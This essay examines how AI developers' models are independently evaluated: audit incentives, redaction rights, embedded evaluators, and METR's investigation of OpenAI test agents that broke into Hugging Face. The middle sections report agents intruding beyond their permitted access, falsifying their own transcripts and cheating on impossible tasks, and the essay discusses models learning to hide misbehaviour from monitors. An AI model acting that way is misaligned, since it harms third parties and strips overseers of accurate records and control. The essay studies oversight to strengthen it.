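Pollution audits in India provide rare experimental evidence on these problems. Since 1996, some industrial plants in the state of Gujarat have had to hire outside auditors to measure their pollution three times a year. Each plant used to choose and pay its own auditor.

According to J-PAL, a research centre that runs randomised trials on poverty and public policy, auditors already needed accreditation and could not do consultancy work for the plants they audited. An audit team could do at most 15 audits a year and could, in principle, lose its certification for inaccurate reports. Despite these safeguards, people suspected that the reports were unreliable.

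Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system over two years. Their trial covered 473 plants, according to *Truth telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, a report published by 3ie, which evaluates development programmes. The researchers left 240 plants in the old system and made four changes for the other 233:

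- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- They had independent teams recheck a random 20% of the audits.
- In the second year, they also paid auditors a bonus for accuracy.

Under the old system, in which factories chose and paid their auditors, auditors systematically reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was typically higher. According to Harvard Business School's summary for managers of *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, audits were 80% more likely to be falsely favourable under this system. This is a relative figure, so if 10% of audits were falsely favourable under the new system, for example, 18% would have been under the old one.

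The plants also polluted less under the new system. This matters more than the improvement in the reports, since it suggests an honest audit can change what the audited company does. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* describes how Gujarat's regulator changed its rules in 2015 to require random assignment.

Rechecking even a fifth of the audits gives auditors a strong reason to be honest. An auditor who falsifies ten reports has about an 89% chance that a second team will recheck at least one of them:

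1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

### How far the analogy holds

A developer that commissions its own evaluation picks the evaluator, pays the fee and can hire someone else next time, much as companies did with auditors under the old system in Gujarat. The auditors' accreditation and the ban on consultancy resemble the conflict rules now proposed for AI. Those safeguards did not stop false reports in Gujarat, so similar rules may not be enough for AI evaluators.

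But the researchers made several changes at once, so the trial can't show how much each contributed. Random assignment might have done little without the rechecks, which might have worked without it. An AI scheme that copied only one of the changes might not produce the same result.

Pollution is also easier to measure than the dangers of an AI model. A second team can take another sample from the same chimney and compare it with a legal limit. METR could not settle on a time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, and no law sets a maximum. Two honest AI evaluators could easily disagree, and a bonus for accuracy would require an agreed way to decide who was right.

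The audits in Gujarat were compulsory, so a plant could not avoid a tougher auditor by skipping the audit. AI developers can usually decline to be evaluated. Assigning evaluators at random would do little if a developer could reject the one it was given.

The trial also dealt mainly with who selects and pays the auditor, and METR already takes no fee. The trial is therefore better evidence about evaluators that depend on developers' fees than about an evaluator that mainly fears losing access.

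### AEF-1 and the AI Assurance Levels

The AI Evaluator Forum, which METR, AVERI, SecureBio and five other organisations founded in December 2025, recommends minimum conditions for independent evaluations in a standard called AEF-1. Adan and colleagues write that, under the standard, evaluators must be able to send the model open-ended queries and should ideally have access to its internals. They also need enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, enough time to be thorough, and freedom to choose the scope and methods and to decide how to present the results. According to Brundage and colleagues, the standard also rules out payment that depends on the findings and requires evaluators to disclose possible conflicts of interest, including financial dependence.

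Readers can use these conditions to judge a particular evaluation. For example, a reader applying them would have noticed the problem with a one-week test. But AEF-1 does less to address evaluators' dependence on developers, because a developer can decline to invite a team back even if its evaluation met every condition. The disclosure rule may also conflict with contracts that forbid disclosing their own terms, unless the developer agrees to an exception.

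Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence readers can have in an audit. The access levels AL1 to AL3 are a separate scale that describes what an evaluator receives. The AALs also cover how long the audit lasts, how much of the company it examines, and how independent the auditors must be. The costs in the table are Brundage and colleagues' rough estimates from January 2026.

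| Level | Typical audit | What the auditors still assume | Who can do it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months on one system | The company's statements are largely true | Auditors who disclose conflicts of interest | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | At least several months, with interviews and internal documents | The parts they sample are typical, and the company isn't actively deceiving them | Auditors with cooling-off periods, several sources of income and published terms | About $1 million or more |
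| AAL-3 (high) | Several years, with authority to examine anything | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several auditors, paid by someone other than the company | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous checks designed to catch deliberate deception | Nobody has a way to cheat that the system's designers have never heard of | Auditors and specialists, probably with government involvement | Several million dollars a year |

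Suppose a company secretly trains a second model. An AAL-1 auditor would examine only the model the company supplied. An AAL-2 auditor might see some records of computing use but could miss the training. An AAL-3 auditor should find a large training run by accounting for the company's computing power, and an AAL-4 audit is meant to detect even fairly small ones.

The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all leading AI systems and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 its authors thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if major investment began soon. METR's study of Anthropic in autumn 2026 was closer to AAL-2 than to AAL-1 because it included interviews and internal documents, although Anthropic's own researchers did some of the analysis.

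The levels require payment from outside the audited company only at AAL-3 and above. This is a weakness, because a small firm doing a three-week test for its only customer may be under more pressure than a large auditor with a contract for several years. Brundage and colleagues recognise the wider problem and call for progress by the end of 2026 on other ways to pay for audits at every level.

A limit on the share of an audit firm's income that comes from any one client would help, but it is hard to apply in such a small industry. Other professions often set the limit at 10% or 15% of the firm's annual fees. With a 15% limit, a firm needs at least seven clients. A firm that audits only five leading developers earns an average of 20% of its fees from each, so it must exceed the limit with at least one. One suggestion is that AI may need a higher threshold, or that audit firms could take on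 other kinds of work and clients.

### Pooled funds and outside assignment

A pooled fund separates the developer's money from its choice of evaluator. Companies pay into the fund, and a regulator or another independent body uses it to pay auditors. A levy of 0.01% on a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue would raise $1 million, roughly the estimated cost of one AAL-2 audit. The developer could not withhold the auditor's fee after a critical report, but the body running the fund would also need protection from the industry's influence.

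Brundage and colleagues also suggest that insurers or business customers could pay. An insurer that covers the harm a model causes wants an accurate estimate of the risk, because it loses money if the estimate is too low. This incentive extends only to the harms the policy covers, so an insurer that excludes catastrophic losses has little reason to pay for tests of catastrophic risks. The paper does not recommend any single funding arrangement, because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work.

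Outside assignment would also take the choice of evaluator away from the developer, but it needs enough qualified evaluators to choose from. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full time on safety evaluations of leading AI models. METR had about 21 to 50 staff and Apollo about 15 to 20. If only two organisations can test for a certain kind of deception, even random assignment will give each developer the same evaluator half the time.

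Random rechecks would be easier to introduce, because they need no change in who pays for the first evaluation. A second team could repeat a random sample of the tests and compare its results with the published ones. The developer would have to keep the same checkpoint available to the second team, and the first team would have to keep its prompts, settings and records. The second team could then tell an honest disagreement about scoring from a result the first team had softened.

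## Who decides what is published

A second team can recheck a result only if the first team was free to publish it. Evaluators who test public models can usually publish what they find. Those who see an unreleased model or a company's internal documents generally sign a contract that gives the developer some control over their report.

### Four rights over a report

A developer may have the right to correct facts, remove confidential material, approve the text or block publication. Readers can infer different things from a published evaluation depending on which of these rights the developer had.

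| Developer's right | If a report appears | If no report appears |
|---|---|---|
| Correct facts | The conclusions and the choice of evidence are the evaluator's own | The evaluator decided not to publish |
| Remove confidential material | The conclusions are the evaluator's own, but some evidence may be missing | The evaluator decided not to publish, perhaps because too little was left |
| Approve the text | The developer accepted every sentence, perhaps after changes | The two sides may have failed to agree |
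| Block publication | The developer did not object strongly enough to stop it | The developer may have disliked the findings |

A developer's right to correct facts does little harm as long as the evaluator can reject corrections it thinks are wrong. A right to approve the text gives the developer much more power, because it can withhold approval until the evaluator softens a sentence. An evaluator that wants to publish before the model's release has little time to argue.

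The right to remove confidential material depends on what counts as confidential. OpenAI's published contract terms include even an unreleased model's outputs. That covers almost everything an evaluator observes before a release, so the right to remove it is close to a right to block the report.

Blocking reports can mislead the public even if every published report is accurate. Suppose evaluators test ten models and find serious problems in three. If developers block two of those three reports, the public sees serious problems in one of eight models (12.5%) instead of three of ten (30%). Readers can correct for this only if they know that the two unpublished evaluations took place.

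A developer's legitimate trade secret can also be evidence of risk. Suppose a company finds a way to train a model to keep working on a hard problem for days. Competitors would pay for the method. If the method also taught the model to get around security rules blocking its progress, outsiders would need to know about it to judge how dangerous the next model might be. A person familiar with evaluators' past dealings with developers told Reuters that such overlap can lead to arguments and redactions. A contract that lets a developer remove trade secrets will therefore sometimes let it remove evidence of danger, even if it acts in good faith.

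### The note on GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve METR's June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR had produced under a standard NDA. METR added a note about its independence, describing an informal understanding that OpenAI was checking for confidential information and not approving conclusions about safety or risk. METR said it had not changed its conclusions, takeaways or tone because of the review.

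The contract gave OpenAI more power than this understanding did. METR told readers that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR could freely publish only the parts that relied on information that had become public.

OpenAI had the right to block much of the important content in METR's report, because METR's main judgements relied partly on OpenAI's benchmark scores and incident reports. Without these, METR could still have reported its own unreliable measurement and the public trend in AI capabilities, but it would have had to omit much of its reasoning.

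OpenAI does not seem to have used this right, and the published report included unflattering findings about Sol. But an informal understanding protects an evaluator only as long as both sides respect it. If METR had concluded just before the launch that Sol was too dangerous to release, OpenAI could have relied on the contract instead.

METR accepted these terms because it wants developers to be able to share technical details with outsiders confidentially. It also thought it reasonable for a developer to check a report for accidental leaks, and it wanted to try different kinds of outside evaluation without the friction of a formal oversight relationship. These are good reasons for a trial, and METR acknowledged the limits by telling readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability". The report is good evidence of what METR believed, but weaker evidence that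 METR could have published a much worse finding.

METR had better terms for its report on four companies, published only five weeks earlier, because those companies had no right to approve the public text. The same evaluator can work under different terms, so readers need to see them in each report.

### What OpenAI let the investigators ask

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR investigated the agents' behaviour with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings. METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted about $400,000 in computing credits for the investigation.

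On 29 July, OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions:

- Which models took part, and did OpenAI use them for its own work or only for testing?
- What instructions did the agents have?
- What did they do, and in what order?
- What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
- Did they try to conceal their actions?
- Did they work together, and how?
- Did the nature of the test contribute to their behaviour?

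OpenAI asked for the question about the test. The question was sensible because the benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs are impossible to attack in the intended way, and METR found that an impossible task led agents to look for ways to cheat. The question could also shift some of the blame from OpenAI's models to the benchmark.

The agreement excluded the questions most relevant to future risk. The team could not examine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced it, or whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances. It also could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, or the quality of the company's own investigation and planned fixes.

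The period was also limited, running from 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI had said publicly that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May and continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

### Six days over three visits

OpenAI originally planned a single two-day visit. The team arrived on the evening of 29 July and received about 80 transcripts of individual agents' actions and raw chains of thought. It asked for more and got about 200 others, along with 1.2 million entries from the agents' main message board. The full set of entries arrived late on the last day. In its first draft, the team warned that it could not draw confident conclusions because it did not know how OpenAI had selected the records or what was missing.

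The team then sent OpenAI a list of the records it would need to check whether it had seen everything relevant, and offered to publish without them if it could state what was missing. OpenAI chose this option because collecting all the records would take much longer, but invited the team back to ask questions and continue the analysis.

During the second visit, on 5 and 6 August, the team estimated how much was missing from its transcripts. It picked 100 messages at random and found 15 about the attack on Hugging Face, but could trace only three of those to an agent in the transcripts. With so few messages, the true share of traceable attack messages could have been anywhere from about 4% to 48%. OpenAI repeated the exercise with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and traced 25% of them. OpenAI put the true share at roughly 30%, so the team had been working without most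 of the relevant activity.

OpenAI deserves credit for checking this criticism and responding to it. On the third visit, on 15 and 16 August, it supplied about 1,200 transcripts selected by a simple search that the team could understand. Some were already in the earlier set, so the team had about 1,300 in total. The team sampled another 100 messages, traced 93 to the exact action that produced them, and believed it had found the agents behind six more.

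The extra records changed the findings. The team learned that some agents had falsified small parts of their own transcripts, which affected at least 7% of the set. It also learned that a recurring word in the messages, which it had taken for a phase of a project, was the name of an agent, usually one that had organised much of the others' work. The team would have missed both facts if it had stopped after two days, as originally planned.

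Even in the final set, most of the transcripts were missing a small amount of activity, and none had timestamps for each action. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the timestamps with the time and computing power available, so the team estimated them from moments when an agent had happened to look up the time.

### The model they could not query

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI called HPIM, short for "highly-persistent internal model". The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The team could not query HPIM. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either.

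This may have been a sensible security measure, but it ruled out an important kind of experiment. The team could not put HPIM in a similar situation with one thing changed, such as being given a solvable task, to see whether it still misbehaved. The team could study only what the agents had already done.

The team also had far more material than it could read. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the team used copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. The copies wrote more than a thousand pages. Sol had taken part in the attack, and METR found that it often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, it failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. METR did not catch Sol lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed.

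OpenAI helped the team work faster by letting it process ten times as many tokens per minute on the last visit as on the first. But the team still had the problem of relying on a participant in the incident to describe it. METR thought a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of Sol's mistakes, but six days was far too short for people to do the work themselves.

### What OpenAI removed, and what the authors admitted

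OpenAI agreed at the start that the team could describe the general scope and terms of the investigation, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. The private version of the report contained more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' chains of thought. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so the team selected the most important and paraphrased others, marking the paraphrases with curly brackets. OpenAI also removed some information about how it had trained and used HPIM, and METR noted this in the text.

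Even when a redaction is marked, readers may be unable to check a result. For example, METR first estimated that technical resets had erased 7.5% of the agents' activity after they found the message board, but later decided that the true figure was around 3% to 4%. OpenAI redacted the reasons for the correction, so readers have to trust METR's judgement.

METR stated at the top of the report that OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to the team's conclusions. This is reassuring, but it covers only the conclusions the team was allowed to reach. The statement could still be true if OpenAI had removed evidence of similar incidents in training, for example, because that question was out of scope.

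OpenAI gave four rounds of feedback between 2 and 24 August. In response, the team made corrections and changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. OpenAI therefore had more influence over this report than over METR's evaluation of Sol, where METR said it had not changed the tone. The team published on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own report, which the team had not seen in advance.

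In a footnote, the authors said they had known their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents, and that this had affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting. They stood by their substantive claims and thought the investigation had set a strong precedent.

The admission is unusually candid, but it doesn't identify which passages changed. The investigators were concerned about their own future access, and also that the public would know less if developers stopped inviting investigators altogether. But whatever the motive, a softened passage gives readers less information, and METR's statement about redactions does not cover softened wording.

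Critics objected online that the team was too small and the questions too narrow. Some were troubled that the team had relied on Sol and could not query HPIM. One argued that the report was not independent, because OpenAI could redact it and could refuse to invite the authors again, and that OpenAI gained the good publicity of an independent investigation without the scrutiny. This critic blamed OpenAI, not the authors, and wanted the kind of access and editorial independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates accidents. Others were glad to have the report because the only alternative was OpenAI's own account.

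The critics are right about the report's scope, which is a more serious problem than the redactions. The report gives a detailed and fairly damaging account of what the agents did. It includes much less about why they did it or whether it could happen again, and better redaction rules would not have changed that.

### METR's proposal for investigating incidents

On 28 July, the day before the agreement with OpenAI, METR published a proposal on how outsiders should investigate such incidents and share the findings. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and examine the most serious ones in depth. It would ideally like independent researchers to lead these investigations, or at least review them thoroughly.

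METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months, so it suggested that narrower ones could come first to give the public and other parties the basic facts sooner. For a full investigation, it proposed much deeper access than the team received at OpenAI.

| Access METR proposed | What the team had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not HPIM |
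| Complete transcripts or test environments | Nearly complete transcripts by the third visit |
| Interviews with staff | Detailed conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | None, because the origins of the behaviour were out of scope |
| Ideally, experiments that remove parts of the training data | None, for the same reason |

Publishing in stages makes sense after an incident, because other companies may need a warning before anyone understands the cause. But a developer could treat the first report as final. The first agreement should therefore set a date for deciding whether to continue, and the first report should list open questions. The Hugging Face report listed what it excluded, but its agreement covered only the narrow investigation.

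### The negotiations of October 2026

In September, Anthropic's chief executive said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence". Reuters then reported on private talks about evaluators who would work inside the two companies. Two people familiar with the talks said that, as recently as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what these evaluators could publish.

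The companies worried that evaluators might take secrets to competitors. One of the people said the companies were discussing whether to have employees watch the evaluators work, and whether to bar anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. According to one person, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on by 8 October.

Anthropic told Reuters that this description did not fit all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria and conclusions, and what they published. For new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got to know each other.

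This gives the least freedom to new firms, which also have the least protection if a developer drops them. They have an incentive to be agreeable at first to earn the better terms. Anthropic has some reason for caution, since a new firm may not yet recognise which details are sensitive. But a right to remove confidential details would address this without giving Anthropic approval over the conclusions.

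OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. This would improve on the written terms for the Sol report, which required OpenAI's approval. But Reuters had also seen a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. If the contract defined "confidential" very broadly, the developer could still control much of what is published, even without the right to approve the full text.

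Evaluators set out their own minimum conditions in an open letter in September: independent control of findings, broad access to AI companies and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI. Protection from retaliation matters because an evaluator with full publication rights may still fear losing access to the next model. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

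### Rules that could work

Evaluators and developers should settle the rules before testing begins, when neither knows what the results will be. Evaluators can make this easier by publishing their own conditions. For example, SecureBio has published a set of principles, based on the AEF-1 standard, that it follows in every model assessment. A published policy gives a small evaluator a reason to refuse a bad clause and lets readers see when the evaluator has made an exception.

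**Marking redactions.** The simplest rule is that every redaction must leave a visible mark with a short reason, such as "details of training removed to protect a trade secret". This places little burden on the developer, and readers can see whether the gaps fall in an unimportant appendix or in the main argument. Sometimes the mark would give away a secret, so the evaluator and developer have to agree on a vaguer description, as METR and OpenAI did. Marks also don't reveal changes in tone.

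An evaluator that has seen the full evidence can tell readers whether the missing parts affect its conclusions. The Hugging Face report did this in one sentence. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR read Anthropic's unredacted report and discussed what the company planned to remove from the public version. METR promised to update its review if later changes to the public version materially affected its opinions.

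OpenAI says it lets evaluators disclose major redactions. That isn't enough, because readers learn that something is missing but not whether it matters. The evaluator should also say whether the missing evidence would make the developer look better or worse. If it can't, readers should treat its conclusion with more caution.

An evaluator should withdraw a result if the developer insists on removing certain basic details. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), suggests what these might be. Evaluators should explain what they measured, how and why, and describe the test conditions well enough for readers to judge whether the results apply elsewhere. Readers need the explanation to tell whether the test measured the right thing. If the conditions are left out, a company could present a result from an artificial test as proof that a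 model is safe in ordinary use.

If the evaluator and developer can't agree on a redaction, a neutral reviewer could decide. In a Financial Express opinion article, a business adviser and investor proposes an independent reviewer with security expertise for cases where disclosure could enable harm. The developer could still correct errors and supply more evidence. The public report would always include the evaluator's conclusion, the reasons for any redactions and whether the two sides seriously disagreed.

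An outside reviewer would stop the developer from deciding its own disputes, but if the developer chooses and pays the reviewer, the reviewer has the same conflict of interest as an evaluator who depends on fees. The reviewer would also need a short deadline, because a developer can benefit from delay even if it loses the dispute. A practical solution would be to publish the undisputed parts on time, mark where the disputed passage was removed, and add it later if the reviewer allows it. Trade secrets would be harder to judge than security risks, since the reviewer would have to weigh a company's commercial loss against the public's need to know.

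An evaluator could send the complete report to a regulator and publish a redacted one. This would help most when the key evidence is too sensitive to publish. After Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during tests, the company said its normal safeguards would have prevented the break-ins. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, replied that nobody outside Anthropic could check this claim while the company withheld the records. A regulator with the records could test the claim without publishing them.

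The evaluator should send this version directly to the regulator before the developer edits it, or the regulator may receive a text that the two sides have already softened. The NDA has to allow this explicitly, and the regulator needs the power to act on the evidence and staff who can understand it. The public still could not check the evidence, but it would no longer have to rely only on the developer and an evaluator that hopes to be invited back.

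## Evaluators working inside the developer

An embedded evaluator works inside the developer for weeks or months, with access to its internal systems, but stays on the payroll of an outside organisation. This lets the evaluator pursue a question across records without waiting for another invitation. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to such arrangements in autumn 2026, on very different terms.

### How embedding differs from a visit or a job

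On a site visit, outsiders spend a few days answering questions they have agreed on with the company, often using records the company selected. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack consisted of three such visits. A contractor may stay for months and see as much as an employee, but the company sets the task and usually owns the results. An employee may know more than any evaluator, but their manager can decide not to pursue a subject, and they can be fired for publishing without permission.

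An embedded evaluator should see roughly what an employee sees, but choose their own methods, reach their own conclusions and answer to someone outside the company. Working in the developer's office doesn't guarantee any of this. If the developer sets the task and reads the results first, the evaluator is closer to a contractor, whatever their title. Before the agreements of autumn 2026, METR had placed staff inside both Anthropic and OpenAI for three weeks at a time to test how the companies monitor their AI agents.

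### What an evaluator can learn by staying

A pre-release test lasts only a short time and can't show what the company did with the results. If a safety test went badly, an evaluator on the premises could see whether the company delayed the release, fixed the problem, or repeated the test until the model passed.

Staying longer also helps with problems that come and go. Suppose a company's monitoring of its AI agents fails in one week out of ten, at random, and leaves no trace in the records. An evaluator who visits for a week has a 10% chance of being there when it happens. For one who stays 17 weeks, or about four months, the chance is much higher:

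1 − 0.9¹⁷ ≈ 0.83

The evaluator might still not notice the failure. If the company keeps good records, a visitor could find it afterwards, so a long stay is most useful where the records are poor.

Working inside the developer during training would also help evaluators address METR's worry that a successor to GPT-5.6 Sol might only have learned to avoid detection. Evaluators who can see what the training rewarded, and query checkpoints from before and after the misbehaviour disappeared, have a better chance of telling whether the model stopped misbehaving or just learned to hide it.

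Employees can also point out what an evaluator has missed, as Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, argued to Boise State Public Radio. An evaluator who has only documents may not know that another important one exists.

### What Amodei and Altman promised

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Embedded evaluators were the first step of his plan, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic pledged to give the evaluators employee-level access, and Amodei wanted them to publish key findings free of editorial control.

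The same day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded that OpenAI would do likewise and promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to its internal systems. OpenAI also promised editorial independence, and said in September that companies and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing and disclose their methods and conflicts of interest. Companies could still protect sensitive information, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*.

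"Employee-like" access is a loose standard, because employees in different jobs have access to different things. An accountant at OpenAI presumably can't read the code that trains its models. In October, METR proposed a more precise standard, writing that evaluators running experiments on unreleased models would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. Mother Jones reported that this included the training code and the company's simulation tools. METR's wording is a fair way to read Altman's pledge. It still allows limits, since an employee who studies deception by models doesn't need customers' billing records.

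### Faculty and METR at Anthropic

In September, Anthropic said its first embedded evaluator would be Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic had not yet settled what Faculty could see or how it would report. The planned work includes evaluating models, attacking them as an adversary would, and judging whether they behave as intended.

Faculty is owned by Accenture, which has a large commercial relationship with Anthropic, the company Faculty is going to evaluate. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*, Anthropic and Accenture have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards. Anthropic's requirements for evaluators include expertise, deep access, freedom to publish, and independence, which means having no shares in Anthropic and not depending on it financially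 or operationally. It is hard to see how a subsidiary of Accenture meets the independence requirement, even if Faculty's own fee is small.

METR was the first independent evaluator to work inside a developer. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* says Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks.

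Evaluators still cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic fears that evaluators who also work for other companies could leak the architecture. Of the three exclusions, this one matters most for safety. The reassuring part of METR's report on four companies rested on their models being unable to reason at length without that reasoning being visible, which depends on the architecture. METR therefore has to ask for details it may need for its main conclusion. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when there is a good enough reason.

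Anthropic gave METR the best publication terms that any developer is known to have given an embedded evaluator. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted content.

Anthropic plans three tiers of access, and METR is the only evaluator in the top one. NDTV reported that evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can contest. SecureBio is in the lowest tier, although Anthropic said it would consider moving it up after its current review.

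In mid-October Anthropic said its partnerships with evaluators other than METR were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. Faculty was therefore below the top tier, and if it was in the lowest tier, it would need Anthropic's approval to publish. That would be editorial control, which Amodei said evaluators should be free from. Anthropic was also in talks with Hugging Face.

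METR has promised that its report will describe the scope, access and other limits of its work. It published its study of Anthropic's research speed on 5 November, three weeks after the announcement. But the study seems to have begun in August, so it is hard to say how much the embedding contributed to it.

### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire for the first phase of its own programme. Transluce is a research lab that builds tools for examining AI systems. Goodfire is a company specialising in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works.

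The table compares the agreements at the time of the announcement. The terms come mainly from OpenAI's and Apollo's statements, which thezvi quotes at length.

| Term | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Could models secretly work against their developer, and would its safeguards notice? | What misaligned behaviour occurred in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including any its own checks missed? | How good and how complete are OpenAI's alignment tests? | What can a model's internals reveal about problems in training? |
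| Duration | Four months | Not stated | Six weeks, with about eight more intended for early 2027 | Not stated |
| Models and records | Selected models and checkpoints, training data and code, test results, monitoring records | Checkpoints from that run, with records of training, tests and monitoring | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents | Internals of models during training |
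| Access to staff | Employees OpenAI has approved | Not stated | Researchers OpenAI has approved | Works with OpenAI's researchers |
| Payment | Not stated; Apollo usually charges a market price | No fee; METR accepts computing credits | Not stated | Not stated |
| Publication | Two reports, with redactions | Findings, with redactions | Nothing public about internal-only models | "Learnings and findings" as the work proceeds |

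Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task. It can also reward cheating that nobody notices, so METR's question is useful. METR is restricted to a single training run, but it can set its own priorities there and change its searches and experiments as it learns more. OpenAI has also agreed in principle to a second, broader METR assessment of its monitoring, but the two have not settled the scope.

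Apollo has the largest published time commitment. If its six researchers work full time for four months, they will spend about 500 person-days at OpenAI. The three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent 18 person-days on site.

Goodfire's work looks more like a contractor's. OpenAI says the findings are mainly for its own researchers, who will use them to make its models safer. This could be valuable, since faults found during training are easier to fix. But Goodfire will be helping to improve the models, so somebody else should judge whether they are safe. According to a report by The Information that thezvi describes, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests some independence, but Goodfire could still be sold to OpenAI, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms.

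### Apollo's rules on evidence, staff and attestations

Apollo has published its terms in the most detail. It will assess four claims:

- OpenAI's training did not reward models for subversion, meaning secret work against the developer's intentions.
- Strong tests and deliberate attacks do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI's staff were using them.
- If a model did reason about subversion, OpenAI could detect the reasoning.

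The second and third claims depend heavily on the fourth. If a model can plan without leaving readable reasoning, finding no plots in the records is much less reassuring. Apollo will write one report about training and another about tests, internal use and detection. Each will list the questions Apollo could not assess.

OpenAI can limit the evidence at two points, the first of which is when Apollo asks for it. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo will get relevant code and data and the results of training runs, including rewards and any available reasoning. It can also query checkpoints. But access covers only the claims, models and periods the two sides have agreed on, and OpenAI may withhold material that is technically infeasible to supply, a security risk or valuable intellectual property. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold anything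 merely because it is unfavourable.

OpenAI may also ask Apollo to redact confidential information from what it publishes, including the evidence behind a conclusion, though again not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how each redaction affects its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. The word "simply" weakens this limit on redactions. Trade secrets and evidence of risk often overlap, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's real reason for a redaction was the trade secret or the evidence of risk.

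Conversations have stricter rules. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what an employee says only if OpenAI attests to it or there is independent proof.

If an approved engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week during training, Apollo can check the monitoring records and report any gap it finds there. If those records are outside the agreed scope, it has to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say that it asked for one and did not get it, and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it can't publish what the engineer said.

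The rule has a sensible purpose, because an employee can be mistaken and readers may take a published remark as established fact. But when Apollo asks OpenAI to attest to something that only three approved people know, OpenAI can probably guess who mentioned it. And an employee who isn't approved has no way to raise a concern with Apollo privately. METR had proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would solve both problems, though Apollo would still need to check what it heard.

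### How far the agreements meet the pledge

In its announcement, OpenAI promised access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use" and linked the programme to its commitments under the White House accord. According to thezvi, the announcement did not mention Altman's pledge. Critics quickly pointed out the difference between the announcement and the pledge.

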